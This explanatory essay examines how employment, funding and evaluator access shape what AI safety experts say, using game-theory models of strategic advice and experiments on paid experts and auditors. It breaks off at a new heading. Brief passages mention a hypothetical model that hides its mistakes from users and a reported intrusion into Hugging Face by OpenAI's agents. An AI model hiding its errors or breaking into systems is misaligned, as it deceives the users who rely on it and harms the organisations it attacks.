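# How institutional position shapes what AI safety experts say

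## The claim and who it is made about

Much of what the public knows about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence comes from people with a stake in the subject. Some of them work for AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others test those companies' models and need the companies' permission to do so, and many of the rest depend on grants from donors with strong views about the danger. Some critics say these ties lead experts to soften their warnings, while others say they lead experts to exaggerate.

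Both complaints rest on the claim that two experts with the same evidence may say different things because of who employs them, funds them or gives them access. This is a causal claim, meaning that the same person with the same facts would have spoken differently in another job. Nobody can observe what that person would have said in the other job, so the claim is hard to prove or refute.

A person's institutional position is who employs, pays or funds them, who grants them access, and what they could lose by speaking. A conflict of interest is an interest that could make someone's professional judgement less reliable, whether or not it does. An evaluator who owns shares in the company she tests has a conflict of interest even if her report is entirely sound, so listing her conflicts does not show that she has written anything misleading.

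An expert's institutional position could change what they say in four ways. For example, an evaluator might have tested an unreleased model and concluded that it probably hides its mistakes from users.

| Form | What the expert does | What the evaluator would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Softening | States a conclusion more mildly than her own reading of the evidence supports | "The model may sometimes report its errors incompletely." |
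| Overstatement | States a conclusion more strongly than her own reading of the evidence supports | "The model will deceive anyone who relies on it." |
| False balance | Gives two positions equal weight when she does not think the evidence is equal | "Experts disagree about whether the model hides its mistakes." |
| Silence | Keeps a relevant conclusion to herself | A report on the model's coding skill that leaves the hidden mistakes out |

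The standard in every row is what the speaker believes, which may not be true. An expert who believes the danger is small and says so is not softening her view, even if she is badly wrong. To show that someone has softened or overstated their view, an observer needs some evidence of what that person privately thinks, and such evidence is scarce. Silence is even harder to detect, because there is no statement to compare with the person's private view.

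### What each group could lose

Safety staff at AI developers risk their salary, equity and job. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leadership on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of what people can. When he left in 2024, he wrote in a public essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, that people who work inside an organisation struggle to judge it impartially, and that he was sure some bias had entered his own work despite his efforts. He also found the company's limits on publishing too tight, though he thought some limits reasonable and had helped to write them. Business Insider reported his remark that people inside OpenAI felt that speaking up "has big costs". Some consequences can outlast the job, as with a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise a current or former employer. In October 2026, three former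 OpenAI employees alleged in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company had fired them for outspokenness or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Both depend on the developer to give them access again. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". At least one case supports his claim. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before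 release, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the evaluators' own voluntary standard, AEF-1. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

Individual evaluators also have career interests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed to an assessment of Anthropic during which one evaluator was discussing a job there. AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation, so the answer on the form was "No".

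Some of an evaluator's interests weigh against a mild report. It depends on its reputation, which a string of flattering verdicts would ruin. Firms that sell security testing may even profit from alarm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for services sold by Irregular, a company whose researchers helped design the study.

Government institutes that test AI models depend on ministers or legislators for money and political support, and on developers for cooperation. An institute that embarrasses a company could lose early access to its next model, and one that contradicts its own government could lose its budget. It is hard to say how often either happens, since the institutes can be as secretive as the companies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described a lawsuit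 against US agencies and complaints that they had revealed very little about how they test the most advanced models.

University researchers are less independent than they look, because they need grants, computing power and, in many cases, a future job in industry. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty, and 97 per cent of those working on ethics, had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. These figures count a small grant from long ago the same as a current salary, so they measure exposure to industry rather than bias. Academics can also lose access to the models they study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks a ban or legal action. In March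 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

Nonprofits and campaigners answer to donors and compete for public attention. A group that called the danger modest would have trouble raising money to fight it. Yet some of these donors have profited from AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit whose researchers helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy overall if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. A grantee with such a donor therefore has a reason to sound alarmed about AI in general, but also a reason not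 to damage the companies whose shares may pay for its next grant.

### Why outsiders depend on these people

These interests would matter less if anyone could inspect the evidence. Developers hold most of the information about their unreleased models and internal failures. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company keeps some of this information private because part of it could help malicious actors and part, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show the material to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions, so the public gets their judgement of the evidence without seeing it.

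Claims about incidents raise the same difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The number is an allegation in a lawsuit, and an ordinary reader cannot check it.

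Evaluators see more, but not everything. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, may speak only with staff whom OpenAI selects, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove material from a report before publication, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

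Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, compare the situation in tech research to one in which only oil companies held the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had good legal grounds for keeping it private. The comparison is a little too strong for released AI models, since anyone can experiment on them, but it fits unreleased models and internal incidents. Readers cannot check statements about these, so they fall back on asking who made the statement.

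### Three explanations for what experts say

Hiscott is among those who think that institutional position softens experts' warnings. She argues that companies do a large share of AI safety research, have published less and less of what they find since 2020, and have a profit motive not to look for problems or not to report them. She cites the tobacco industry as a precedent. Other industries do show a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount, for instance, that scientists with tobacco money were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. How far this pattern applies to AI is an open question, and Hiscott concedes that the analogy is limited because some leaders of AI companies talk publicly about the dangers of their products.

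Experts also sometimes make statements against interest, which harm or risk harming the speaker or the speaker's institution. METR (2026) had reasons to stay cordial with Anthropic, but after reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, it wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This proves that an evaluator in METR's position can publish a harsh judgement, though we can't tell from it how many harsh judgements went unpublished.

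Kevin Bass thinks that institutional position leads experts to overstate the danger of AI. In a long post on X, Bass (2026) argued that Anthropic shares given to charity by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz support a network in which the same foundations fund both METR and journalism about AI catastrophe, so that the warnings grow louder as Anthropic grows, whatever the facts are. The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check the post's accuracy. Bass valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion. That looks like an upper limit, because Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of a company valued at $965 billion, or about $7.7 billion.

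Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Berger said they did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz's reply answers a charge of personal enrichment, but not Bass's main point, that the foundation has more to give when Anthropic prospers. If Bass is right, organisations in the network should overstate the danger of AI in general but treat Anthropic leniently. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against such leniency.

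In another version of the inflation argument, warnings are marketing. Hiscott describes this as a cynical reading, in which company leaders stress or overstate the risks so that regulators will see those leaders as the only people able to manage the risks. But Brundage looked forward to independence partly because people so often dismiss industry warnings about rapid progress as hype. If he is right, suspicion of marketing gives a worried employee a reason to tone down a warning, or to resign before giving it.

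Experts may also differ mainly because the evidence is thin and they read it differently. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the evaluator Transluce, comes close to this position. When NPR asked him whether current evaluations are sufficient, he said, "There isn't easily a single answer." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research illustrated why in comments to KPBS. He thinks it is very difficult to know whether test results reveal much about a model's behaviour outside the test, but he also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not pursuing long-term goals of their own. Someone with the same employer who gave the first opinion more weight could reject the second. Neither man was discussing motives, and thin evidence leaves more room for bias, because a slanted reading of an ambiguous result is hard to catch.

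### Selection and influence

If staff at AI companies turn out to be less worried than other researchers, two different processes could produce that gap: selection and influence. Selection means that people with certain views choose certain institutions, or the institutions choose them. Influence means that an institution changes what people believe or say after they join it or take its money.

Selection alone can produce a large gap between what a developer's staff say about AI risk and what other researchers say. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 50 think the risks are severe and 50 think they are manageable. A developer hires 20 of them, and because optimists are more eager to apply, 15 of the 20 think the risks are manageable. Even if everyone keeps the same view and reports it accurately, a survey would find that 75 per cent of the developer's staff call the risks manageable, against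 44 per cent of the other researchers. Selection can also have the opposite effect, since people who fear AI have an obvious reason to join a safety team.

Selection and influence can both occur in one career. Brundage was so excited by the announcement of OpenAI in 2015 that he stayed up all night writing about it, well before he worked there, which is an example of selection. He later suspected himself of bias from working closely with colleagues every day, and that would be influence.

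The distinction affects what one can fairly say about a person. Influence implies that the expert would have spoken differently elsewhere. Selection does not, but it can mislead the public just as badly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. The money helps those scientists publish and win promotion, and over time the literature comes to favour the company even though every author is honest. A wider range of funders might counter this, but rules that protect employees who speak out would not.

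Staff at different institutions may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. Safety staff at a developer may have watched an unreleased model for months. If that has made them calmer or more frightened, their disagreement with outsiders falls outside the claim, because the two groups did not have the same facts. Even when the facts are the same, we can't tell from a gap which group's statements have shifted. If company staff put the chance of some disaster at 5 per cent and staff at a campaigning nonprofit put it at 30, the company staff may be softening their view, the campaigners may be overstating theirs, or each group may be reporting exactly what it believes. Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as what the same people said before they changed jobs.

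## Why an honest expert may shade a statement

An expert can say less than she knows without wanting to deceive anyone. Economists have studied how this happens since the early 1980s, mostly with small mathematical models of an adviser and a listener. In these models the adviser's messages are "cheap talk", meaning that the adviser loses nothing by sending them and the listener can't check them. Much of what experts say about unreleased AI systems fits that description. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects two assumptions that economists sometimes made, that such talk would generally lead to efficient outcomes and that it was never credible.

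### When adviser and listener want different things

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact and a listener who has to act on it. Suppose the fact is how dangerous an AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely beforehand. The listener is a regulator who wants restrictions to match the danger exactly. The adviser wants them 10 points stricter, and the regulator knows this. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual restrictions and the ones they want, so large errors hurt much more than small ones. The regulator can't commit in advance to how she will respond to the advice.

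Complete honesty can't last under these conditions. If the regulator believed every number, an adviser who put the danger at 40 would say 50 and get exactly the restrictions she wanted. The regulator would expect this and subtract 10, which would give the adviser a reason to add more.

The regulator can still believe the adviser if her messages are vague. Suppose she says only "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An adviser who sees a danger of 20 wants restrictions of 30. Saying "low" gets her within 15 points of that and saying "high" only within 35, so she tells the truth. The cutoff is 30 because at that level of danger she wants restrictions of 40, which is 25 points from either response.

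Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium, meaning a stable pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, takes this form, with the adviser revealing only which range the danger lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum* to the article, found incorrect statements in the proof but confirmed the theorem.) Wolitzky (2024) derives the ranges for the case above in the lecture notes for *Lecture 4*. Each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it, where *b* is the adviser's bias. A bias of 10 therefore allows at most two ranges. A bias of 2 allows five, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. With a bias of 25 or more, the adviser can say nothing credible.

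The regulator in this model is never fooled on average, because she knows about the adviser's bias and allows for it, but she gets less precise information. This hurts the adviser too. Wolitzky shows that with squared losses both sides prefer the equilibrium that conveys more, so the adviser would gladly promise exact numbers if anyone could enforce the promise. An expert who says only that a system poses "some risk" may therefore be giving the most precise answer that her audience would believe.

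The assumption that the listener can't verify anything often fails for AI. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older line of models, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. An evaluator who publishes full test transcripts is closer to these older models. The assumption that the listener knows which way the adviser leans, and how far, often fails too. Hiscott and Bass disagree even about which way AI safety experts lean, and a listener who doesn't know the direction faces a different problem from the one these assumptions describe.

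### Hiding a true warning in order to be heard later

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but can't prove it. In his example, a social scientist who isn't racist concludes that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken.

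The same model applies to an official who takes advice on whether AI systems are dangerous. Each system is either dangerous or safe, with equal probability. The adviser sees a sign of which it is, and the sign is right more than half the time but not always. The adviser is either "good" and shares the official's goals, or "bad" and wants the strictest possible response whether or not the system is dangerous. The official doesn't know which kind he has. He hears the advice, acts, then finds out whether the system was dangerous and revises his opinion of the adviser. The two then repeat the process with a new system.

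Morris solved the game by working backwards from the last round. In that round nobody has a reputation left to protect, so a good adviser reports what she saw and a bad one always says "dangerous". The more the official trusts the adviser, the more weight he gives a warning. Suppose the sign the adviser sees is right 75 per cent of the time, and the official initially puts the probability of danger at 50 per cent. If he is certain that the adviser is good, a warning raises his estimate to 75 per cent. If he thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that she is good, it raises his estimate to only about 53 per cent.

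In the earlier round, a good adviser therefore already wants to be trusted later. Suppose the official initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a bad adviser cares equally about both rounds. If good advisers always tell the truth, Morris's formulas give the following results.

| What the adviser says | What the official later learns | Chance, in his eyes, that she is good |
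|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | The system was safe or dangerous | 100% |
| "Dangerous" | The system was dangerous | 43% |
| "Dangerous" | The system was safe | 20% |

In the middle row, the adviser's reputation fell from 50 per cent to 43 even though her warning was correct, because bad advisers give that warning more often than good ones. If she had wrongly called the same system safe, the official would have trusted her completely.

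Hiding the warning also does harm, because the official will then restrict a dangerous system too lightly. With the numbers above, the good adviser tells the truth unless the later decision matters roughly twelve times as much as the present one. That condition is hard to meet when there are only two decisions. It is more plausible for an evaluator who expects to advise on a long series of increasingly capable AI systems and regards today's as minor.

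Once good advisers start to hide warnings, their incentive to hide them grows. A warning becomes more likely to have come from a bad adviser, so giving one does more damage to an adviser's reputation. The official also learns less from "safe", because good advisers say it whether or not it is true, so a false "safe" does less harm and is more tempting. Morris proved that if the later round matters enough, advice in the earlier round conveys no information, so the good adviser's attempt to distinguish herself from the bad one fails.

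He also noted, as a consolation, that advice is certain to become uninformative only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. This is less comforting for AI, because his model treats each round's question as independent of the last, whereas an official may need small warnings about one AI system to prepare for the next.

Experts have a reason to hold back statements that would confirm their audience's suspicions about them. A researcher funded by donors who fear AI may withhold a true warning because people already suspect her of alarmism. Safety staff at an AI developer have a similar reason to withhold a true reassurance, since it would make them sound like company spokesmen. By Morris's logic, some company employees may therefore sound more worried in public than they are.

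Some experts face both suspicions at once. An evaluator that takes access from AI companies and money from worried donors may look captured to one reader and alarmist to another. Morris briefly considered this case and concluded that honesty can survive if only two messages are possible and the two feared biases are equal and opposite. If the adviser can choose among many messages, he expected the messages to cluster in the middle. This is the formal case for an incentive to appear balanced. An expert who thinks the evidence points one way can still say "the evidence is mixed", and neither group of suspicious readers will hold it against her.

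An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is more likely to be distinguishable from a biased one. If she can prove what she saw, concern for her reputation can keep her honest. Morris's result therefore applies more to information an expert can't prove, such as her overall sense of how risky a system is, than to a score on a published test. Audiences would not necessarily be better off if they stopped judging experts by what they say, because fear for her reputation sometimes makes a bad adviser report honestly, and her statements help the listener learn what kind of adviser she is. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm done when honest advisers shade their statements.

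Asking more experts doesn't always help either. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models a listener who consults experts one at a time, at a cost, some of whom may be secretly biased. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones to discourage him from asking anyone else, and he can end up worse off when more experts are available.

### Agreeing with the expected answer

Experts also want to look competent, and this can distort their advice even if nobody suspects them of bias. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves, because their careers depend on looking like good forecasters. In their model, two managers decide one after the other. Each is either smart, with useful private information, or dumb, with useless information, and neither knows which type they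 are. The labour market then judges them by their choices and the outcome.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd only if smart managers tended to make similar mistakes. In that case, two managers who disagree both look more likely to be dumb, so the second has a reason to agree with the first. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that this condition is needed only in a special case. In the simplest version of the model, that case is when both outcomes are equally likely at the start. Otherwise, managers' wish to be right is enough to make them herd.

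Suppose two evaluators test the same AI system in turn. People put the chance that it is dangerous at 60 per cent, and each evaluator's findings are right 70 per cent of the time. Asha finds signs of danger and says so, which raises people's estimate to 78 per cent. Ben then finds signs that the system is safe. The two findings cancel out, so he puts the chance of danger at 60 per cent. He will probably look better if he says "dangerous", so he does. He would also have said "dangerous" if he had found signs of danger, although the chance would then have been 89 per cent. His audience therefore learns nothing from him and stays at 78 per cent. Later evaluators are in the same position as Ben, so they soon form a consensus that rests on Asha's test alone.

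Copying can also be innocent. People making decisions for themselves may sensibly follow the crowd if the public evidence outweighs their private evidence. Economists call this statistical herding. Ben's belief that the system was probably dangerous was reasonable, but as an adviser he was wrong to withhold the finding that should have lowered everyone's confidence.

Ottaviani and Sørensen later studied a more general version in *Reputational cheap talk* (2006). Their expert sees a detailed signal, and her audience later learns the truth and judges how good her information was. They proved that, outside special cases, she can't credibly report everything she saw. In their main examples she is tempted to shade her report towards what people already expected, since an extreme forecast is more likely to look badly informed. In one example, a stable outcome is for her to say only whether the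 true figure is above or below the expected one. Her message is vague, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, but here she has no stake in what the listener does.

The wish to look competent can make an expert want to exaggerate rather than be cautious. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that this happens when she knows how good she is and the audience takes her statement as her full considered estimate. Better-informed people tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so a more extreme forecast makes her look better informed.

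These models need care when applied to AI, because they assume that the audience eventually learns who was right. People may learn within months whether a system can write working malware, but a claim about human extinction may not be settled for decades. Until then, they have little to judge an expert by except whether she agrees with other experts, which probably makes her more likely to give the expected answer. That answer might be "manageable" at an AI developer and "severe" at a campaigning nonprofit, so the same wish to look competent could lead experts to soften their statements at the first and overstate the risk at the second.

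### Believing the convenient conclusion

All of these advisers know what they think and choose what to say, but an expert engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely comes to believe the conclusion that suits her. She usually does this by looking for faults in unwelcome results and accepting welcome ones as they stand. Mayraz found a simple form of this in a 2011 experiment, in which people randomly assigned to be sellers predicted higher prices than those assigned to be buyers.

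Uneven checking can have a large effect even if each check is sound. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous AI models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Because a flag would delay a launch, an evaluator at the company repeats the test only when it flags a model, and reports a problem only if the second run also flags it. If errors in the two runs are independent, she reports 81 per cent of the dangerous models and 1 per cent of the safe ones. The share of dangerous models she misses nearly doubles, from 10 per cent to 19, even though each step looked like good scientific practice. A campaigner who repeats only the reassuring tests would wrongly report more safe models as dangerous.

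Colleagues can make this worse. An employee whose shares depend on her managers' decisions gains little from noticing a danger they have decided to ignore, and the knowledge would be painful. If she can't change their minds, sharing their optimism is easier. The bias Brundage suspected in his own work at OpenAI is closer to this shared optimism than to deliberate silence.

An expert whose institution has led her to talk herself into optimism accurately reports what she believes, so she isn't softening her statements. Anonymity would help Morris's adviser speak freely, but it wouldn't change what this expert says.

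### What a warning from a reluctant expert is worth

A listener who knows that an expert tends to soften warnings can correct for it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous. An independent expert warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. A softening expert is equally skilled but dislikes giving warnings, and warns about 50 per cent of the dangerous models and 2 per cent of the safe ones.

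| | Independent expert | Softening expert |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 200 dangerous models | 180 | 100 |
| Warnings about the 800 safe models | 80 | 16 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 69% | 86% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 2.7% | 11.3% |

The independent expert is right in 180 of 260 warnings (69%), and the softening expert is right in 100 of 116 (86%). The softening expert's warnings are stronger evidence of danger because she gives them only when the signs are hard to ignore. But her silence is much weaker evidence of safety, since 100 of the 884 models she doesn't warn about are dangerous.

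An expert who softens her statements is not necessarily the better one to have. She fails to mention half of the dangerous models, while the independent expert misses a tenth. A listener also benefits from her credible warnings only if he knows that she softens. If he thinks she is independent and she says nothing, he will put the danger at 2.7 per cent when it is really 11.3 per cent. Listeners who know about a bias do seem to allow for it. In a laboratory experiment in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, decision makers partly discounted a recommendation when they knew that the adviser gained more from it, and their behaviour largely matched the predictions of cheap-talk models.

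Statements against interest are especially credible. When an AI developer's employee says that her company's new model is dangerous, she risks her job, so she probably wouldn't say it on weak evidence. The economic models support this. In the last round of Morris's game, only a good adviser says "safe", so the official fully believes an adviser who says it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser who wants strict rules speaks most precisely when the danger is low. With a bias of 2 points, the lowest range she reports is 4 points wide and the highest is 36. Wolitzky describes the extreme case, a report of no danger at all, as a confession, because an adviser who wants a strong response has no reason to make that claim falsely.

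### When the warning pays

This reasoning fails if the listener misjudges the speaker's interest. Suppose a third expert gains from alarm. She might sell security testing or raise money to fight AI risk, or she might run an AI company and hope that frightened regulators will trust only her. She warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous models, like the independent expert, but also about half of the safe ones. Of her 580 warnings, 180 are correct, so a warning from her raises the chance of danger from 20 per cent to only 31 per cent. A listener who mistakes her for a reluctant insider will put the chance at 86 per cent.

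When an AI company's chief executive says "Our technology could be catastrophic", the statement can be strong or weak evidence, depending on whether it goes against the executive's interest. It does if it mainly invites regulation that would cost the company money, but it serves that interest if it mainly impresses investors or keeps smaller rivals out of the market. It may do all of these things, and outsiders can rarely tell which effect the executive expects to be largest. Narrower statements are often easier to judge. For example, a company seems to gain little, apart from credit for candour, by announcing that a particular safeguard failed last month.

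In the earlier round of Morris's game, a bad adviser who cares enough about the future will sometimes say "safe" against her immediate interest to earn that credit, so that the official trusts her when more is at stake. Suppose the official again starts at 50 per cent, and a bad adviser who sees signs of safety admits it half the time. Saying "safe" then raises his trust in her to 67 per cent instead of 100. As long as good advisers are truthful, however, the statement is just as informative about the AI system as before, because both kinds say "safe" only when they have seen signs of safety.

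A listener can therefore believe an admission without trusting everything the speaker says next. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is more credible because METR had something to lose by making it. The criticism is weaker evidence that METR's next favourable review will be equally frank, since an evaluator that meant to be lenient later would also benefit from having been harsh once.

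## Experiments on experts who are paid by one side

A psychologist who testifies for the prosecution may rate an offender as more dangerous than a psychologist for the defence does. This gap could arise even if neither side influenced its expert, because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. To rule out this selection, researchers have to assign experts to sides at random, as several teams have done with forensic psychologists, auditors and academics. None of the participants were evaluating AI systems, so how far the results apply to AI experts depends on how similar their work is.

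### Psychologists who scored the same offenders

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. The four files all came from real past cases, according to Big Think. The researchers led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Each expert scored the offenders on two common risk assessment tools. The deception was necessary because lawyers in real cases seek out experts they expect to support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains.

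Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Murrie and colleagues report a largest gap of 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then score higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. Other gaps were smaller, and the researchers claim only that some experts showed the effect. The gap also doesn't show which side's experts shifted their scores, because an expert hired by neither side might have agreed with either group.

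The experts did not recognise the bias in themselves. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores to compare with everyone else's, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, this did not change their minds. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist at the University of South Florida, told the magazine that people in his field tend to think "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". An expert's sincere assurance that her funding does not affect her is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

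### Do biased experts believe what they report?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to find out whether experts slant their reports on purpose or come to believe the slanted version. They began with 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five accounting cases for which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the investor's auditors.

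The cases were hypothetical and the auditors had no real client to please, so the effect could be larger in practice. These auditors also had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time, and when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

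To test private beliefs, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with 224 paid volunteers, most of them in their twenties. The volunteers worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Each adviser commented on the client's valuation of a company, and then the buyer and seller negotiated its price. Each adviser was also told to give the experimenter a private valuation that was as impartial as possible. A panel of finance and accounting professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of that.

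The bias persisted even though advisers earned more for accurate valuations. In one experiment, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. In the other, the figures were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but they greatly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

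Some advisers received a flat fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups' private valuations, so having a client seems to have been enough to cause the bias. But each combination of client and payment had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. Advisers who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were also not significantly more biased, but the experiment could have missed a real effect there too.

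Payment did affect the advisers' reports to their clients. Those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation outright only 17 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for the others. Their lower rate of endorsement was not a sign of independence, because two thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the valuation further in the client's favour. An evaluator's report can likewise contain many criticisms and still serve the company that commissioned it.

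These volunteers were not professionals, and $3 is a small reward for overcoming a bias. They also gave their private valuations just after advising one side. AI evaluators don't normally start by helping a developer negotiate, so they may find it easier to stay impartial.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat seem to have known that many of their reports were false. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. To prevent abuse, it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors had apparently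 not taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the reform and left the others under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
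- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, with nothing from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also rechecked some plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors, so that they could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups. The particle readings in this table measure solid matter in the air from a plant's boiler, and "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

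| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

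Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at a plant that paid it directly. Because each firm is compared with itself, the difference can't be due to more honest firms joining the reform. This is unusually direct evidence that an expert's institutional position can change what she reports, though the estimate is less certain when Duflo and colleagues compare each reading with its recheck.

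The reformed plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants, mostly because of cleaner water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because more accurate audits changed a plant's behaviour only where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70 per cent of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

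The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got every part. Reported pollution at those plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else could have changed then.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor who was not rechecked could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for instance if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

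### Researchers who switched from numbers to words

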